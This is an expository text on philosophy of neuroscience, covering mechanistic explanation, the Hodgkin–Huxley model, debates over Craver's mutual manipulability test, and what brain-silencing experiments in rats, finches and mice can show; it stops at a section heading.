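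Researchers can then decompose the system in two ways. In a functional decomposition, they divide the overall task into smaller operations. For example, biochemists divided the process by which cells get energy from food into three main stages: glycolysis, the Krebs cycle, and a final stage in which the cell makes most of its ATP, the molecule that carries the energy. In a structural decomposition, they look for parts. Microscopists found that mitochondria, small bodies inside the cell, have an inner membrane with many folds, several years before anyone knew what the folds were for. They later found that the folds carry tiny knobs. Craver points out that not every way of dividing a system is useful, because we could dice a cell into cubes and no cube would perform an operation.

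Localisation links the two decompositions by assigning each operation to a part. Glycolysis happens in the fluid outside the mitochondria, the Krebs cycle inside them, and the final stage on the folds. A successful link is evidence that both the part and the operation exist. Microscopists had been reporting the Golgi apparatus since the nineteenth century, but in 1949 Albert Claude and George Palade argued that it was an artefact of the stains, and they made similar-looking structures from similar materials. Palade later found that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi region, where the cell concentrates them into small packets. Serious researchers then stopped doubting that the structure existed.

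The last step is to show that the parts, working together, would produce the phenomenon. For simple systems we can imagine each part moving in turn. The psychologist Mary Hegarty timed people and tracked their eyes as they solved problems about pulleys, and found that they worked through the pulleys one at a time, although real pulleys all move at once. Participants also found it harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. This method soon fails when a system has feedback or many simultaneous changes, so researchers use equations or computer simulations instead.

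### The action potential

Nerve cells send signals along their fibres as action potentials, brief spikes in the voltage across the cell's membrane. At rest, the inside of the cell is about 70 millivolts negative relative to the outside. During a spike it becomes positive for about a millisecond and then returns to rest. Hodgkin and Huxley (1952), in *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction*, described how this happens in the giant nerve fibre of the squid, which is thick enough to fit an electrode inside.

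The difficulty was that the voltage changes how easily ions cross the membrane, and the ions that cross change the voltage. Hodgkin and Huxley broke this loop with a voltage clamp, a circuit that supplies whatever current it takes to hold the voltage at a chosen value. In Pearl's notation, they measured the current under do(V = v). They also replaced most of the sodium in the surrounding fluid with choline, which cannot take its place in crossing the membrane, and so worked out how much of the current sodium carried and how much potassium carried. In modern notation, their equation for the total current is

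I = C dV/dt + gₖn⁴(V − Vₖ) + gₙₐm³h(V − Vₙₐ) + gₗ(V − Vₗ)

- I is the total current through each square centimetre of membrane, counting outward current as positive.
- C dV/dt is the current that goes into charging the membrane. V is the voltage inside the fibre relative to the outside, dV/dt is how fast it changes, and C is the membrane's capacitance, or how much charge it stores per volt.
- gₖ and gₙₐ are the largest possible conductances for potassium and sodium. Conductance measures how easily current flows. gₗ is the constant conductance of a small leak of other ions.
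- Vₖ, Vₙₐ and Vₗ are the voltages at which each of these currents stops, because the electrical force on the ions balances their tendency to spread to where they are scarcer.
- n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that change with voltage and time. The fraction of the potassium conductance in use is n⁴, and the fraction of the sodium conductance in use is m³h.

Each of these three numbers follows an equation of the form dn/dt = α(1 − n) − βn, where α and β depend on the voltage. We can think of n as the proportion of gates that are open. Closed gates open at rate α, and open gates close at rate β.

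At rest m is about 0.05 and h about 0.6, so m³h is less than 0.0001 and almost no sodium gets through. A small rise in voltage makes m rise quickly. Sodium enters and raises the voltage further, which raises m again. If m reaches 0.9 while h is still 0.4, then m³h is about 0.29, several thousand times its resting value. Meanwhile h falls, which shuts off the sodium, and n rises, which lets potassium out, so the voltage drops back.

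Hodgkin and Huxley had fitted the equations to clamped membrane, where no spikes occur. They then used them to calculate what an unclamped fibre would do. The equations gave a spike of the right shape and size, with a threshold and a period afterwards in which the fibre resists firing again. Huxley found the spike's speed by trying different values on a hand-cranked calculator, since a wrong value makes the calculated voltage go towards infinity. The result was 18.8 metres per second, against 21.2 in the real fibre. According to the entry *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952* in the CellML model repository, almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue, including heart muscle, build on equations of this form.

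Despite this success, Hodgkin and Huxley did not think they had discovered how the membrane changes its conductance. Nobody knew what the membrane was made of or how thick it was, and they thought their experiments were unlikely to reveal the molecular events. They could exclude some theories, because the changes seemed to depend on the voltage across the membrane and not on the current through it. They also had a physical picture that would account for n⁴, in which potassium crosses wherever four charged particles have moved into position. But they warned that quite different equations might fit the data equally well, and that the success of their equations was not evidence for this picture. They had chosen the fourth power partly for convenience, since a fifth or sixth power might have fitted slightly better but did not seem worth the added complexity.

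The missing parts were ion channels. In 1976 Erwin Neher and Bert Sakmann recorded the current through single channels in muscle and found that it switched on and off in sudden steps. Other researchers later worked out the structure of channel proteins. In Machamer and colleagues' account, the sodium channel contains a corkscrew-shaped stretch of protein with evenly spaced positive charges. As the inside of the cell becomes less negative, it repels these charges, which turns the corkscrew and opens a pore. Charges lining the pore let sodium through more readily than other ions. Structural studies have since revised some of these steps, including how the corkscrew moves. The potassium channel has four similar subunits, each with its own voltage sensor, so the physical interpretation of n⁴ was roughly correct, although the fit of the equations had not been evidence for it.

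Knowing about the channels lets us answer questions that the equations can't. For example, we can represent the effect of pufferfish poison in the model by setting gₙₐ to zero, but the model doesn't explain why the poison has this effect. The reason is that the poison plugs the sodium channel from outside the cell.

### Did the equations explain?

Machamer and colleagues call a description with gaps a mechanism sketch. For example, the biochemist Paul Zamecnik's 1953 diagram of how cells make proteins included the source of energy and the place where the proteins form, but no step that would put the amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, in the right order. A sketch differs from a schema, which leaves out detail that we could supply.

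A description can also have no gaps and still be false. In 1954 James Watson suggested that RNA has holes of different shapes and that each kind of amino acid fits into its own kind of hole. This was a how-possibly model, which describes a way the phenomenon could come about. It was plausible because there was evidence that RNA took part in protein synthesis. But researchers found that the RNA in ribosomes, where cells build proteins, has a similar composition in species whose DNA differs a great deal, so it was unlikely to have enough kinds of holes. A how-actually model describes what really happens. In this case, the amino acids arrive attached to small RNA molecules, which pair with the bases of a messenger RNA.

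In 2011, David Kaplan and Craver proposed a requirement that separates models that explain how something works from models that only describe what it does. In an explanatory model, at least some of the variables must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between these variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. This excludes models that describe only a system's inputs and outputs. Describing only these is like saying that a pill makes people sleepy because it has a "dormitive virtue", or power to cause sleep. Siegel and Craver deny that a model has to include every detail, or that adding detail always makes it explain more, although critics took the requirement as a demand for as much detail as possible.

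Hodgkin and Huxley's equations partly meet the requirement. The separate currents correspond to real flows of sodium and potassium, and the capacitance to a real property of the membrane. In 1952, nobody had identified anything that n, m and h corresponded to. Craver has argued that the equations fell short of explaining the action potential, because they described how the conductances change without showing what changes them. Marcel Weber held that they did explain it, by applying laws of physics and chemistry, such as Ohm's law, to the fibre. Arnon Levy thinks that Hodgkin and Huxley deliberately left out the molecules to show how the whole cell's behaviour results from many small events, whatever those events might be.

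Part of this dispute disappears once we specify what the equations are meant to explain. They explain why a particular fibre fired when someone passed a current through it. They also explain much about the spike's shape, by breaking it down into currents that rise and fall at different times. They do not explain why the sodium conductance depends on the voltage. Levy's point still holds, since someone who wants to know why the spike has its shape may lose nothing by ignoring the molecules.

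### Facts or representations?

Craver and Bechtel disagree about what sort of thing an explanation is. Craver holds what philosophers call the ontic view, which comes from Salmon. On this view, the explanation of the action potential is a set of facts about the nerve fibre, and textbooks and equations explain only in the sense that they convey those facts. Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold the epistemic view that explaining is something people do, with words, diagrams or simulations. Channels were opening and closing for hundreds of millions of years before anyone used them to explain anything. And a false explanation, such as Watson's holes, can't be a mechanism in the world, because the mechanism it describes doesn't exist.

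A defender of the ontic view can answer that Watson's holes never explained how cells make proteins, however satisfying the idea was. Both sides want models to be accurate, so they usually differ little in practice. They differ most over descriptions that are accurate but impossible to follow. A list of the position of every ion in a nerve fibre would contain the relevant facts, but no one could learn from it why the fibre fires. Defenders of the ontic view would call this a problem with the presentation, while defenders of the epistemic view would say that nobody has explained anything yet.

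### Three uses of "mechanism" in neuroscience

Neuroscientists also use the word "mechanism" inconsistently. Ross and Bassett (2024) distinguish three uses in *Causation in neuroscience*, drawing on examples from textbooks, papers, journal guidelines and calls for funding, but they do not count how often each occurs.

In the narrow use, a mechanism is a small-scale physical system that researchers describe in detail, with verbs such as "bind" and "block". The sodium channel is a typical example. In the broad use, nearly any causal system qualifies, including "network mechanisms" that span distant parts of the brain. A researcher might therefore claim to have found a mechanism after showing that one brain area affects another, without knowing how. The third use is not causal and covers, for example, the "neural correlates" of consciousness, which may cause consciousness, be part of what makes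 it up, or merely accompany it.

The confusion has practical effects because journals and funders ask for mechanisms. Reviewers reject papers for lacking "mechanistic insight" but disagree about what would provide it. A funder that uses "mechanism" to mean any causal research may discourage people who don't study molecules, and readers may assume that a "network mechanism" comes with molecular detail. Ross and Bassett recommend that researchers always specify which sense they intend. They also argue for reserving "mechanism" for the narrow sense, since the broad sense adds little to "causal system" and the non-causal one is misleading. Other causal systems would keep names such as "pathway" and "cascade", and could explain just as well as mechanisms. They reject keeping all three senses because they think the senses conflict.

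Many mechanists have instead adopted broader definitions, some of them in response to critics who pointed to causal systems that the early definitions did not fit. Other philosophers complained that the word was becoming empty. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Craver accepts that the concept has had to stretch, but keeps the idea that we explain things by looking back to their causes and inward to their organised parts. This is still narrower than "causal system", because the explanation has to describe what lies between cause and effect or inside the thing explained. Hodgkin and Huxley's currents would count as part of a mechanism in this sense but probably not in the narrow one.

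The boundary between causal and non-causal uses of "mechanism" is also unclear. Ross and Bassett point out that making up something is not the same as causing it. But their own example of a mechanism in the narrow sense, the mechanism for the action potential, is partly made up of sodium channels. These channels causally affect the flow of sodium, while their relation to the action potential as a whole is constitutive. Explaining how something works usually requires both kinds of relation, so the advice to say which is meant seems more useful than a rule about how to use the word.

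### Mechanisms that explain badly

A true description of a mechanism can still be a poor explanation, and Franklin-Hall argues that mechanists have not explained why. The example is a nerve cell that releases neurotransmitter at one end when neurotransmitter reaches the other. The usual explanation describes channels opening, ions entering, and a spike travelling along the cell to the far end. Franklin-Hall constructs three poor explanations that also describe organised parts changing in regular ways.

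One description replaces a step with a side effect. Suppose the membrane trembles slightly whenever neurotransmitter binds to it, and the trembling affects nothing else. We could then say that binding leads to trembling, and that trembling leads to the release of neurotransmitter at the other end of the cell. Another description divides the cell into four chunks of equal length and says that the first changes the state of the second, the second changes the state of the third, and so on until the last chunk releases the neurotransmitter. The third describes the whole process atom by atom.

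Mechanists can exclude the trembling by requiring that each step cause the next. This works if they define causes as Woodward does, because preventing the trembling would not prevent the release. But then, as Franklin-Hall says, the definition of a mechanism has contributed nothing to the solution. If they appeal to activities instead, they need to say what makes something an activity. Machamer and others have answered that activities share no feature that could define them, and that scientists discover what they are. On this view, the only reason mechanists can give for excluding the trembling is that competent scientists would not cite it.

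The quarter-neurons are harder to exclude, since each affects the next. Craver suggests that real parts should be detectable by several independent methods, usable to change other things, present outside contrived laboratory conditions, and stable in their properties. Quarter-neurons pass all four tests. We can measure their voltage in various ways and stimulate them, they exist in healthy animals, and their tendency to pass on a signal is as stable as the behaviour of the whole cell.

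A mechanist could reply that the usual explanation answers more questions. We can use it to work out what happens if a poison plugs the sodium channels, which we cannot do if we know only about quarter-neurons. But by the same standard an atomic description should be better still, and most mechanists think biologists are right to stop well above atoms. Bechtel and Abrahamsen say that each level explains the one above it, so a full account is a cascade of explanations rather than a single one in terms of physics. To apply this rule, we have to know which parts are a mechanism's immediate components, so we need a way to tell a component from an arbitrary chunk. Craver's main proposal is to change the part and observe the whole, and then to change the whole and observe the part. Franklin-Hall argues that quarter-neurons pass this test as well.

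## How can we tell which parts belong to a mechanism?

If a person's heart stops, they can no longer recall words. The heart is a background condition for recall, which means that recall depends on it but it is not part of the mechanism. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, seems to play a different role when a mouse remembers its way around. Philosophers call it constitutively relevant to the phenomenon, meaning that it is a working part of the mechanism. Both the heart and the hippocampus are parts of the animal, and damage to either can ruin its performance, so we need a further test to distinguish their roles.

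### Craver's test

In the 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, Craver proposed a test called mutual manipulability. Suppose a whole, S, does something we want to explain, ψ, and one of its parts, X, does something else, φ. For example, a mouse (S) finds its way (ψ) while its hippocampus (X) produces a pattern of activity (φ). The part's activity is constitutively relevant to the whole's activity if three conditions hold.

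- X is part of S.
- Some ideal intervention on φ changes ψ. If we set φ to the value φ₁, then ψ takes a value f(φ₁).
- Some ideal intervention on ψ changes φ. If we set ψ to the value ψ₁, then φ takes a value g(ψ₁).

The third condition is meant to exclude the heart. Psychologists often test recall with word-stem completion, in which people read a list of words and later complete the words from their first few letters. A large enough change in heart rate will affect how well people do this, but giving them word stems to complete does not normally change their heart rate.

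Craver based the conditions on how neuroscientists connect behaviour to brain regions, cells and molecules. The main example in Craver (2002), *Interlevel Experiments and Multilevel Mechanisms in the Neuroscience of Memory*, is spatial memory. Researchers often study it with the Morris water maze, a pool of cloudy liquid with a platform hidden just below the surface. They can run three kinds of experiment.

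- Interference: they damage or inactivate a part and observe the whole. In 1982, Richard Morris and colleagues found that rats with a damaged hippocampus were poor at finding the hidden platform, although they could swim to one they could see. In 1992, Alcino Silva and colleagues bred mice without the gene for one form of an enzyme, calmodulin kinase II. In slices of these animals' hippocampus, stimulation was less effective at strengthening the connections between cells, and the live mice were worse at learning the maze.
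- Stimulation: they make a part active and observe the whole. For example, they could drive cells in the hippocampus artificially and see whether the animal takes a different route.
- Activation: they set the whole its task and observe the part. When a rat runs through a maze, its hippocampus becomes active.

Interference and stimulation test whether the part affects the whole, and activation tests whether the whole affects the part. Neither direction is enough alone. The hippocampus might become active just because the rat is running, without helping it find its way. Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, warn that a deficit after damage is only provisional evidence, because the damaged part may have been a background condition. Silva's mice also lacked the gene in every cell from the start of life, so the maze result alone does not show that the loss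 mattered in the hippocampus.

Craver uses the test to exclude some by-products too. When a person performs a mental task, blood flow to parts of the brain rises, and brain scanners detect this rise. But Craver argues that preventing the rise would not stop the person from performing the task, so the rise is not part of the mechanism.

However, under Craver's 2007 statement of the test, a part is relevant if it passes in both directions and irrelevant if it fails in both, which leaves a part that passes in only one direction undecided. The heart and the blood flow each pass in one direction, so strictly the test does not exclude them, although Craver treats it as excluding them.

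### Can anyone intervene on a whole?

Craver and Bechtel argue that a whole activity does not act on its own parts. In their example, Hal starts a game of tennis and his muscle cells begin to use more glucose. Playing tennis consists partly of nerve signals reaching the muscles. These signals make the muscles contract, which uses up ATP, and the ADP left over allows the cells to break down more glucose. One part of the activity therefore causes changes in another part, though it is natural to say that playing tennis made the cells use more glucose.

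They insist on this because a cause must be distinct from its effect, and a whole is not distinct from its parts. For example, stopping all of a general's bodily functions and killing him are the same event, so one can't cause the other.

This is a serious problem for Craver's third condition, which requires an ideal intervention on the whole. Such an intervention must not affect the part except through the whole. In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that such an intervention is impossible. Their argument is roughly as follows.

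1. A mouse's navigation consists of what its parts do, so it cannot change unless the activity of at least one part changes.
2. Suppose an experimenter changes the navigation, and the activity of the hippocampus changes too. Either the navigation changed the hippocampus, or the hippocampus changed the navigation, or the experimenter's action changed both by separate routes.
3. The first two options require causation between a whole and its part, which is impossible.
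4. In the third, the action reaches the hippocampus by a route that does not go through the navigation, so it is not an ideal intervention.

Philosophers call an intervention "fat-handed" if it changes its target and also, by another route, something else that could explain the result. A drug that acts on two brain areas is fat-handed, and a more selective drug would solve the problem. But even the most precise tool could not change a whole without changing any of its parts.

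Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that Craver faces a dilemma. If we apply Woodward's definition of an intervention strictly, nothing is constitutively relevant to anything. We could relax the definition to let an intervention also change whatever its target is made of, as Woodward later did for other reasons. But then navigation counts as a cause of the activity in the hippocampus, and constitutive relevance becomes a kind of causation, which Craver denies.

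Their solution is to treat the fat-handedness as evidence. If every intervention on a phenomenon also changes some part in a given set, this suggests the set makes up the phenomenon. Felipe Romero's *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) takes a similar approach, but also requires that every intervention on a component change the whole.

Krickel, in *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance* (2018), objects to both versions. Romero's extra requirement is too strong, since a mechanism can often tolerate some change in a component without behaving any differently. Without the requirement, the criterion applies to sets of parts and gives little information about any one of them. If we stop a moving car by hitting it with a huge hammer, the same blow may break the windscreen, and Krickel finds no grounds in Baumgartner and Gebharter's criterion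 for excluding the windscreen from the mechanism that makes the car go. Researchers also cannot test every possible intervention. And the heart again counts as part of the mechanism for recall, because anything that stops the heart also stops the recall.

### Which way does the explanation run?

Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, argues that mutual manipulability has a fault similar to that of Hempel's account, on which a shadow could explain the height of a flagpole. We want mechanisms to explain phenomena and not the reverse, but Craver describes constitutive relevance as symmetrical, since the part and the whole each depend on the other. A mouse's navigation then seems to explain the activity in its hippocampus just as well as the activity explains the navigation. When Schindler raised this by email, Craver was willing to accept that phenomena might explain mechanisms too.

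Schindler considers two better replies. One relies on the ideal gas law, which also works in both directions. We can change a gas's temperature by changing its pressure, or its pressure by changing its temperature, and in each case the change we made explains the change that followed. Schindler accepts this for two causes at the same level, but thinks it makes little sense to say that a phenomenon explains its own mechanism, even when we changed the phenomenon.

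The other reply is that parthood runs only one way, since the hippocampus is part of the mouse but not vice versa. Schindler rightly objects that Craver cannot say this and also call the relation symmetrical. But Craver could keep the definition and give up only the claim of symmetry. The definition requires both a one-way condition (X is part of S) and a two-way one (each can change the other), so the relation it defines is one-way. The definition would still give no reason why explanations should run from parts to wholes.

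### Stages of a process

Krickel proposes dividing the phenomenon into stages. Suppose a mouse enters the water maze at time t₁, turns left at t₂ and finds the platform at t₄, and that its hippocampus is active in a certain way at t₃. This activity is part of the whole swim, so it can neither cause the whole swim nor be caused by it. But it is distinct from the turn and the arrival at the platform, so the turn can cause it and it can cause the arrival.

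On Krickel's definition, a part's activity is constitutively relevant to a phenomenon if it takes place within the whole during the phenomenon, is caused by some stage of the phenomenon, and causes some stage of it. The activity of the mouse's hippocampus at t₃ qualifies because it would have been different if the mouse had started somewhere else, and if it had been different, the mouse might have reached the platform later. The activity of the mouse's stomach normally meets neither of the two causal conditions.

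The definition applies to one animal on one occasion, so what counts as a component can differ between animals. If a mouse had a weak stomach that growled whenever the mouse moved quickly, and the growling affected how the mouse moved, the stomach would be a component for that mouse. To support a claim about mice in general, researchers have to make the same comparisons in many mice.

Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had already suggested a simpler version, in which a component is whatever lies causally between a phenomenon's input and its output. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (2021), adopt much the same idea. Their example is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when something touches its head. The touch is the input and the backward movement is the output. To test whether a touch-sensitive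 neuron called ALML belongs to the mechanism, researchers would

- silence the neuron, touch the head, and see whether the worm fails to reverse as usual;
- stimulate the neuron and see whether the worm reverses;
- touch the head and see whether the neuron fires as the worm reverses.

These are the same three kinds of experiment as before, but none requires intervening on a whole. Each tests an ordinary causal claim about different stages of one process.

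Craver and colleagues add a fourth requirement, that the neuron's activity match across the experiments. Suppose that a touch makes a neuron fire in rhythmic bursts, and that an experimenter makes the worm turn by driving the same neuron at a steady 80 spikes per second. The neuron is activated in both cases, but in different ways, so the two results together do not show that the bursts have any effect. The amount of activity must match too. Brushing a worm's head makes ALML fire faster, but never enough to kill the neuron, as extreme stimulation can.

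Craver and colleagues say that if a part meets all four requirements, we may conclude that it is a component. But some components will not meet them all. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect, because the other can regulate the concentration of the blood by itself. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, fails for a different reason. Without it, pedalling gets the rider nowhere, but pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and nobody can drive the bicycle forward by changing it. They still count the bracket as a component, even though it gives the same results as the heart does in word-stem completion.

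### Is "causally between" clear enough?

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that the new account abandons the purpose of the old one. The phenomenon is the way the output depends on the input, so touching a worm's head changes the input but not the phenomenon. Changing the phenomenon would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Under the new account, researchers look only for the causes between two events, so explaining by components becomes a kind of causal explanation. This matters more to philosophers who think that constitutive explanation is a separate kind than to a biologist who wants to know how the worm reverses.

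Their second complaint matters more in practice. The new test can show that a part is a component, but never that it is not. In his book, Craver aimed to distinguish good explanations, which include all and only the relevant components, from bad ones. If someone lists the rise in blood flow as part of the mechanism for a mental task, the new test gives no grounds for removing it.

They also argue that a part can pass the test without helping to produce the phenomenon. Their counterexample is abstract, so we restate it with an imaginary worm that has two neurons, M and N. M fires whenever something touches the head. The worm can be in any of three states, which determine what N does and what makes the worm reverse.

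| State of the worm | When N fires | When the worm reverses | Result for N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always | When M and N both fire | Silencing N during a touch prevents the reversal |
| 2 | Only if an experimenter stimulates it | When N fires | Stimulating N produces a reversal |
| 3 | When something touches the head | When M fires | N fires as the touched worm reverses |

If researchers happen to run each experiment in the state where it succeeds, N passes all of them, and its activity matches because it is only ever on or off. But a touch does not make the worm reverse through N in any state. The touch has no effect on N in states 1 and 2, and N has no effect on the movement in state 3.

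The test as written has this gap, but researchers can close it fairly easily. N cannot pass all three experiments in any single state, so running them under the same conditions would expose the problem. As a further check, Baumgartner and Casini recommend holding M at the value it would have had without the touch and seeing whether the touch still makes a difference through N.

The bicycle is a harder case. Pedalling has no effect on the bracket, so the bracket is not causally between the pedalling and the motion in any ordinary sense. If we count it anyway because the process needs it, then gravity, moderate temperatures and the friction of the road seem to be components too. The old account could exclude these because they are not parts of the bicycle, but Craver and colleagues dropped the requirement that a component be part of a larger thing, and presented this as an advantage.

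Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory they first set out in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution*, which develops the idea that fat-handedness is evidence. On this theory, a phenomenon's components are the members of a minimal set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one part in the set. They argue that the best explanation of this link is that those parts make up the phenomenon. The theory counts both kidneys as components and excludes the bracket. It also gives a definite meaning to the claim that something is not a component, but researchers can support such a claim only by searching for a suitable set and failing to find one. Krickel had doubted that scientists reason in this way.

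### What researchers need to show

Philosophers disagree about what constitutive relevance is, but they agree about much of the evidence. Baumgartner and Casini accept that if the input changes a part, and changing the part changes the output, then there is a causal path from the input through the part to the output. To show that such a path exists, researchers need an activation experiment and either an interference or a stimulation experiment. To show that the effect travels along it, they also need to keep background conditions the same, test the part with the kind and amount of activity that the input normally produces, and block other routes where they can. A negative result is weaker evidence, because a backup may have hidden the part's contribution.

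Even a part that passes every test may be an arbitrary chunk, like one of Franklin-Hall's quarter-neurons. The experiments also don't determine what we should explain, and in the water maze that choice affects whether the heart counts as part of the mechanism. Swimming makes an animal's heart beat faster, and if the heart stops, the animal never reaches the platform, so the heart lies on a causal path from entering the pool to arriving. To exclude it, we need a narrower question, such as why an animal can find a platform it cannot see. Morris's results suggest how to test this. Rats without an intact hippocampus could swim to a visible platform but were poor at finding a hidden one, whereas a working heart is necessary for both. Schindler makes a similar point about word-stem completion, where the heart does seem to be part of the answer if we ask why a person can complete words rather than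 having no mental abilities at all.

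## Why can silencing part of a brain mislead?

To find out what a part of the brain does, neuroscientists often silence it and observe what the animal can no longer do. This is the interference experiment from Craver's test. They can silence an area permanently by destroying it, or for seconds or hours with a drug or light. Many prefer brief silencing because it gives the brain little time to compensate. But brief and permanent silencing of the same area can give opposite results, and either can miss the area's contribution to a behaviour.

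### Skills that survive a lesion but not a drug

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015), rats learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat developed its own precise sequence of paw movements. The same laboratory had already found that trained rats could still perform this skill after lesions destroyed their motor cortex, an area that helps control movement. Otchy and colleagues instead injected the motor cortex of five trained rats with muscimol, a drug that inhibits neurons for a few hours. The drug reached much less tissue than the lesions had removed, yet it disrupted the rats' timing and movements. The researchers later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after that the rat performed as well as before. In five other rats, they stimulated the motor cortex using optogenetics,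 a method that makes neurons respond to light. Stimulation too weak to move a resting rat also disrupted the skill.

The results in zebra finches were similar. A male finch sings one learned song with very little variation. An area called HVC generates the song's timing and receives input from another area, Nif. The researchers destroyed Nif on both sides in five birds, which began singing again two days later with almost unchanged songs. In five other birds, they silenced Nif with muscimol. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but produced the shapeless babble typical of young birds or of adults without HVC. The drug had probably not leaked into HVC, because injecting it between the two areas in another five birds did not affect their songs.

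Otchy and colleagues suspected that the sudden loss of input from Nif had disrupted HVC. Birds do not sing for a day or so after surgery, so the same disruption could have passed unnoticed in the birds with lesions. To check, the researchers recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side with an electric current. They tried this in 11 birds and analysed the four that had lost more than 80% of Nif. HVC's activity between songs fell sharply, then recovered with a time constant of about 3.4 hours, making up roughly 63% of the remaining shortfall every 3.4 hours. The birds resumed singing after little more than an hour on average, and some of their first songs were badly degraded. Their songs had recovered by the second day, and by the third, HVC's activity during singing differed from the original by no more than normal drift. Birds that had lost more of Nif showed larger changes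 in HVC, so the loss of Nif, rather than the current itself, probably caused the changes.

HVC may have recovered through homeostasis, in which neurons adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity near its usual level. Otchy and colleagues modelled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons triggers the next and Nif gives every group extra input. As an invented example, suppose a neuron fires when its input reaches 10 units, and it gets 7 from the chain and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, it gets only 7 and stays silent, so the chain can stop there. If the neuron gradually lowers its threshold to 7, it fires again, without practice or help from another area. Removing Nif from the model slowed its songs and often cut them short until the neurons had adjusted. The real songs also slowed and broke off early, then recovered. Strengthening the connections between neurons worked about as well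 in the model as lowering their thresholds, so we can't tell from the model which change occurs. The explanation is less certain for the rats, because the researchers did not know which circuits to record from.

Neurologists use the term diaschisis for the temporary effects of local brain damage on distant areas. Its fading may be one reason why stroke patients regain some movement within weeks even without rehabilitation. Briefly silencing an area can evidently cause similar effects. By Woodward's definition, Nif was a cause of the song on the day of the injection, because changing Nif changed the song. But it would be a mistake to infer that Nif stores or generates the song.

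Lesions also have off-target effects, and these may be permanent. *Methods matter* (Bell and Bultitude, 2018) reviews experiments on the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes. After surgeons removed this area by suction, monkeys were poor at relearning which object earned a reward. But when researchers killed its neurons with a toxin that spares passing nerve fibres, monkeys relearned normally. Removing only a small part of the area, chosen to cut those fibres, also impaired relearning. The suction was fat-handed because it also cut connections between other areas.

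### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues call a circuit permissive if a behaviour needs its activity at the time but gets no essential information from it. A circuit is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. By this definition, Nif is permissive for singing a song the bird already knows. But a circuit's role can differ between behaviours. Young finches need Nif to learn a song by imitation, and rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever task.

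An animal's recovery from losing a brain area doesn't prove that the area was permissive. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) point out in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* that another circuit may have taken over an instructive role. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, tried to separate these possibilities in the primary visual cortex (V1) of mice that had learned to lick when they saw a faint pattern. Seven mice with V1 lesions did much worse the next day, then largely recovered within ten days. These mice also lost many neurons in a part of the thalamus that sends signals to V1, so the remaining deficit might have come from that loss.

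The researchers then used light to silence V1 in 13 other mice, in three stages.

1. For six daily sessions, they silenced V1 on about a third of the trials. The mice needed much more contrast to see the pattern on those trials.
2. For the next six full sessions, they silenced V1 throughout, for about an hour a day. The mice recovered, and by the end they did about as well as on trials without silencing.
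3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials. The mice again did badly on those trials.

Suppose V1 were permissive and a downstream area had adjusted to losing input from V1 during stage 2, as HVC adjusted to losing Nif. That area would no longer need V1, so brief silencing in stage 3 should have done little harm. The same would be true if the mice had permanently relearned the task with another area. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive. On their account, mice can use another source of information when V1 stays silent, but they return to V1 as soon as it works again.

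The mice did not start the daily sessions of stage 2 badly, which is evidence against a downstream adjustment that wore off before stage 3. V1 worked normally between those sessions, so such an adjustment should have worn off then too. It is less clear how quickly the mice recovered, because the paper's text and one of its figure legends give conflicting statistics for the first full day of stage 2. The silencing was also incomplete, since continuous light reduced V1's activity by about 76% in test recordings. The mice may have learned to use the remaining activity, in which case V1 would still be instructive and no other area would have had to take over. The recovery after lesions makes this less likely, though the lesioned mice did not recover completely.

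### Is an instructive cause just a more specific one?

Biologists first distinguished permissive from instructive causes when they studied embryos. In 1924 Hans Spemann and Hilde Mangold transplanted a cluster of cells into a salamander embryo, which then grew a second head. Biologists assumed that this cluster, the "organiser", supplied the instructions for building the head. Later experiments showed that the surrounding cells could already build it and that the organiser only triggered them.

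Woodward suggested that permissive causes are generally less specific than instructive ones. Calcott tested this on an imaginary machine in which a ball drops through one of two slots, bounces off some pins and lands in one of four buckets. The slots stand for a signal such as the organiser's, the pins for an animal's genes, and the buckets for the kinds of cell that can result. Calcott computed where the ball would go for each of about 3.3 million arrangements of the pins. Overall, the choice of slot provides 0.67 bits of information about the bucket, and the arrangement of the pins only 0.26 bits. On a direct comparison, the slots are therefore more specific, although they are supposed to be the permissive cause.

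But the pins determine what each slot does. Their arrangement provides about 8.2 bits of information about how likely each slot is to lead to each bucket. On Calcott's account, an instructive cause has fine control over how another cause affects the outcome. A permissive cause is a switch that is reliable only because of how the instructive cause is set. The philosopher Pierrick Bourrat defends a version of Woodward's idea that also measures how closely cause and effect match one to one. In *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, Calcott objects that DNA could then score high on one measure and low on the other, since different DNA sequences can lead to the same product.

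In the finches, the connections within HVC resemble the pins and Nif resembles the slots, at least until HVC adjusts. Silencing is also limited because it compares only two states, on and off, so it cannot measure a specificity above 1 bit, however much information the area supplies. To learn more, researchers have to change the area's activity in several ways and see whether the behaviour changes to match. In 2008 Michael Long and Michale Fee did this by cooling HVC by several degrees. The song slowed by up to 45% with little change to its sounds, whereas cooling the next area downstream had no visible effect on the song's timing. This is better evidence that HVC sets the pace of the song than silencing alone could provide.

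### When either of two parts is enough

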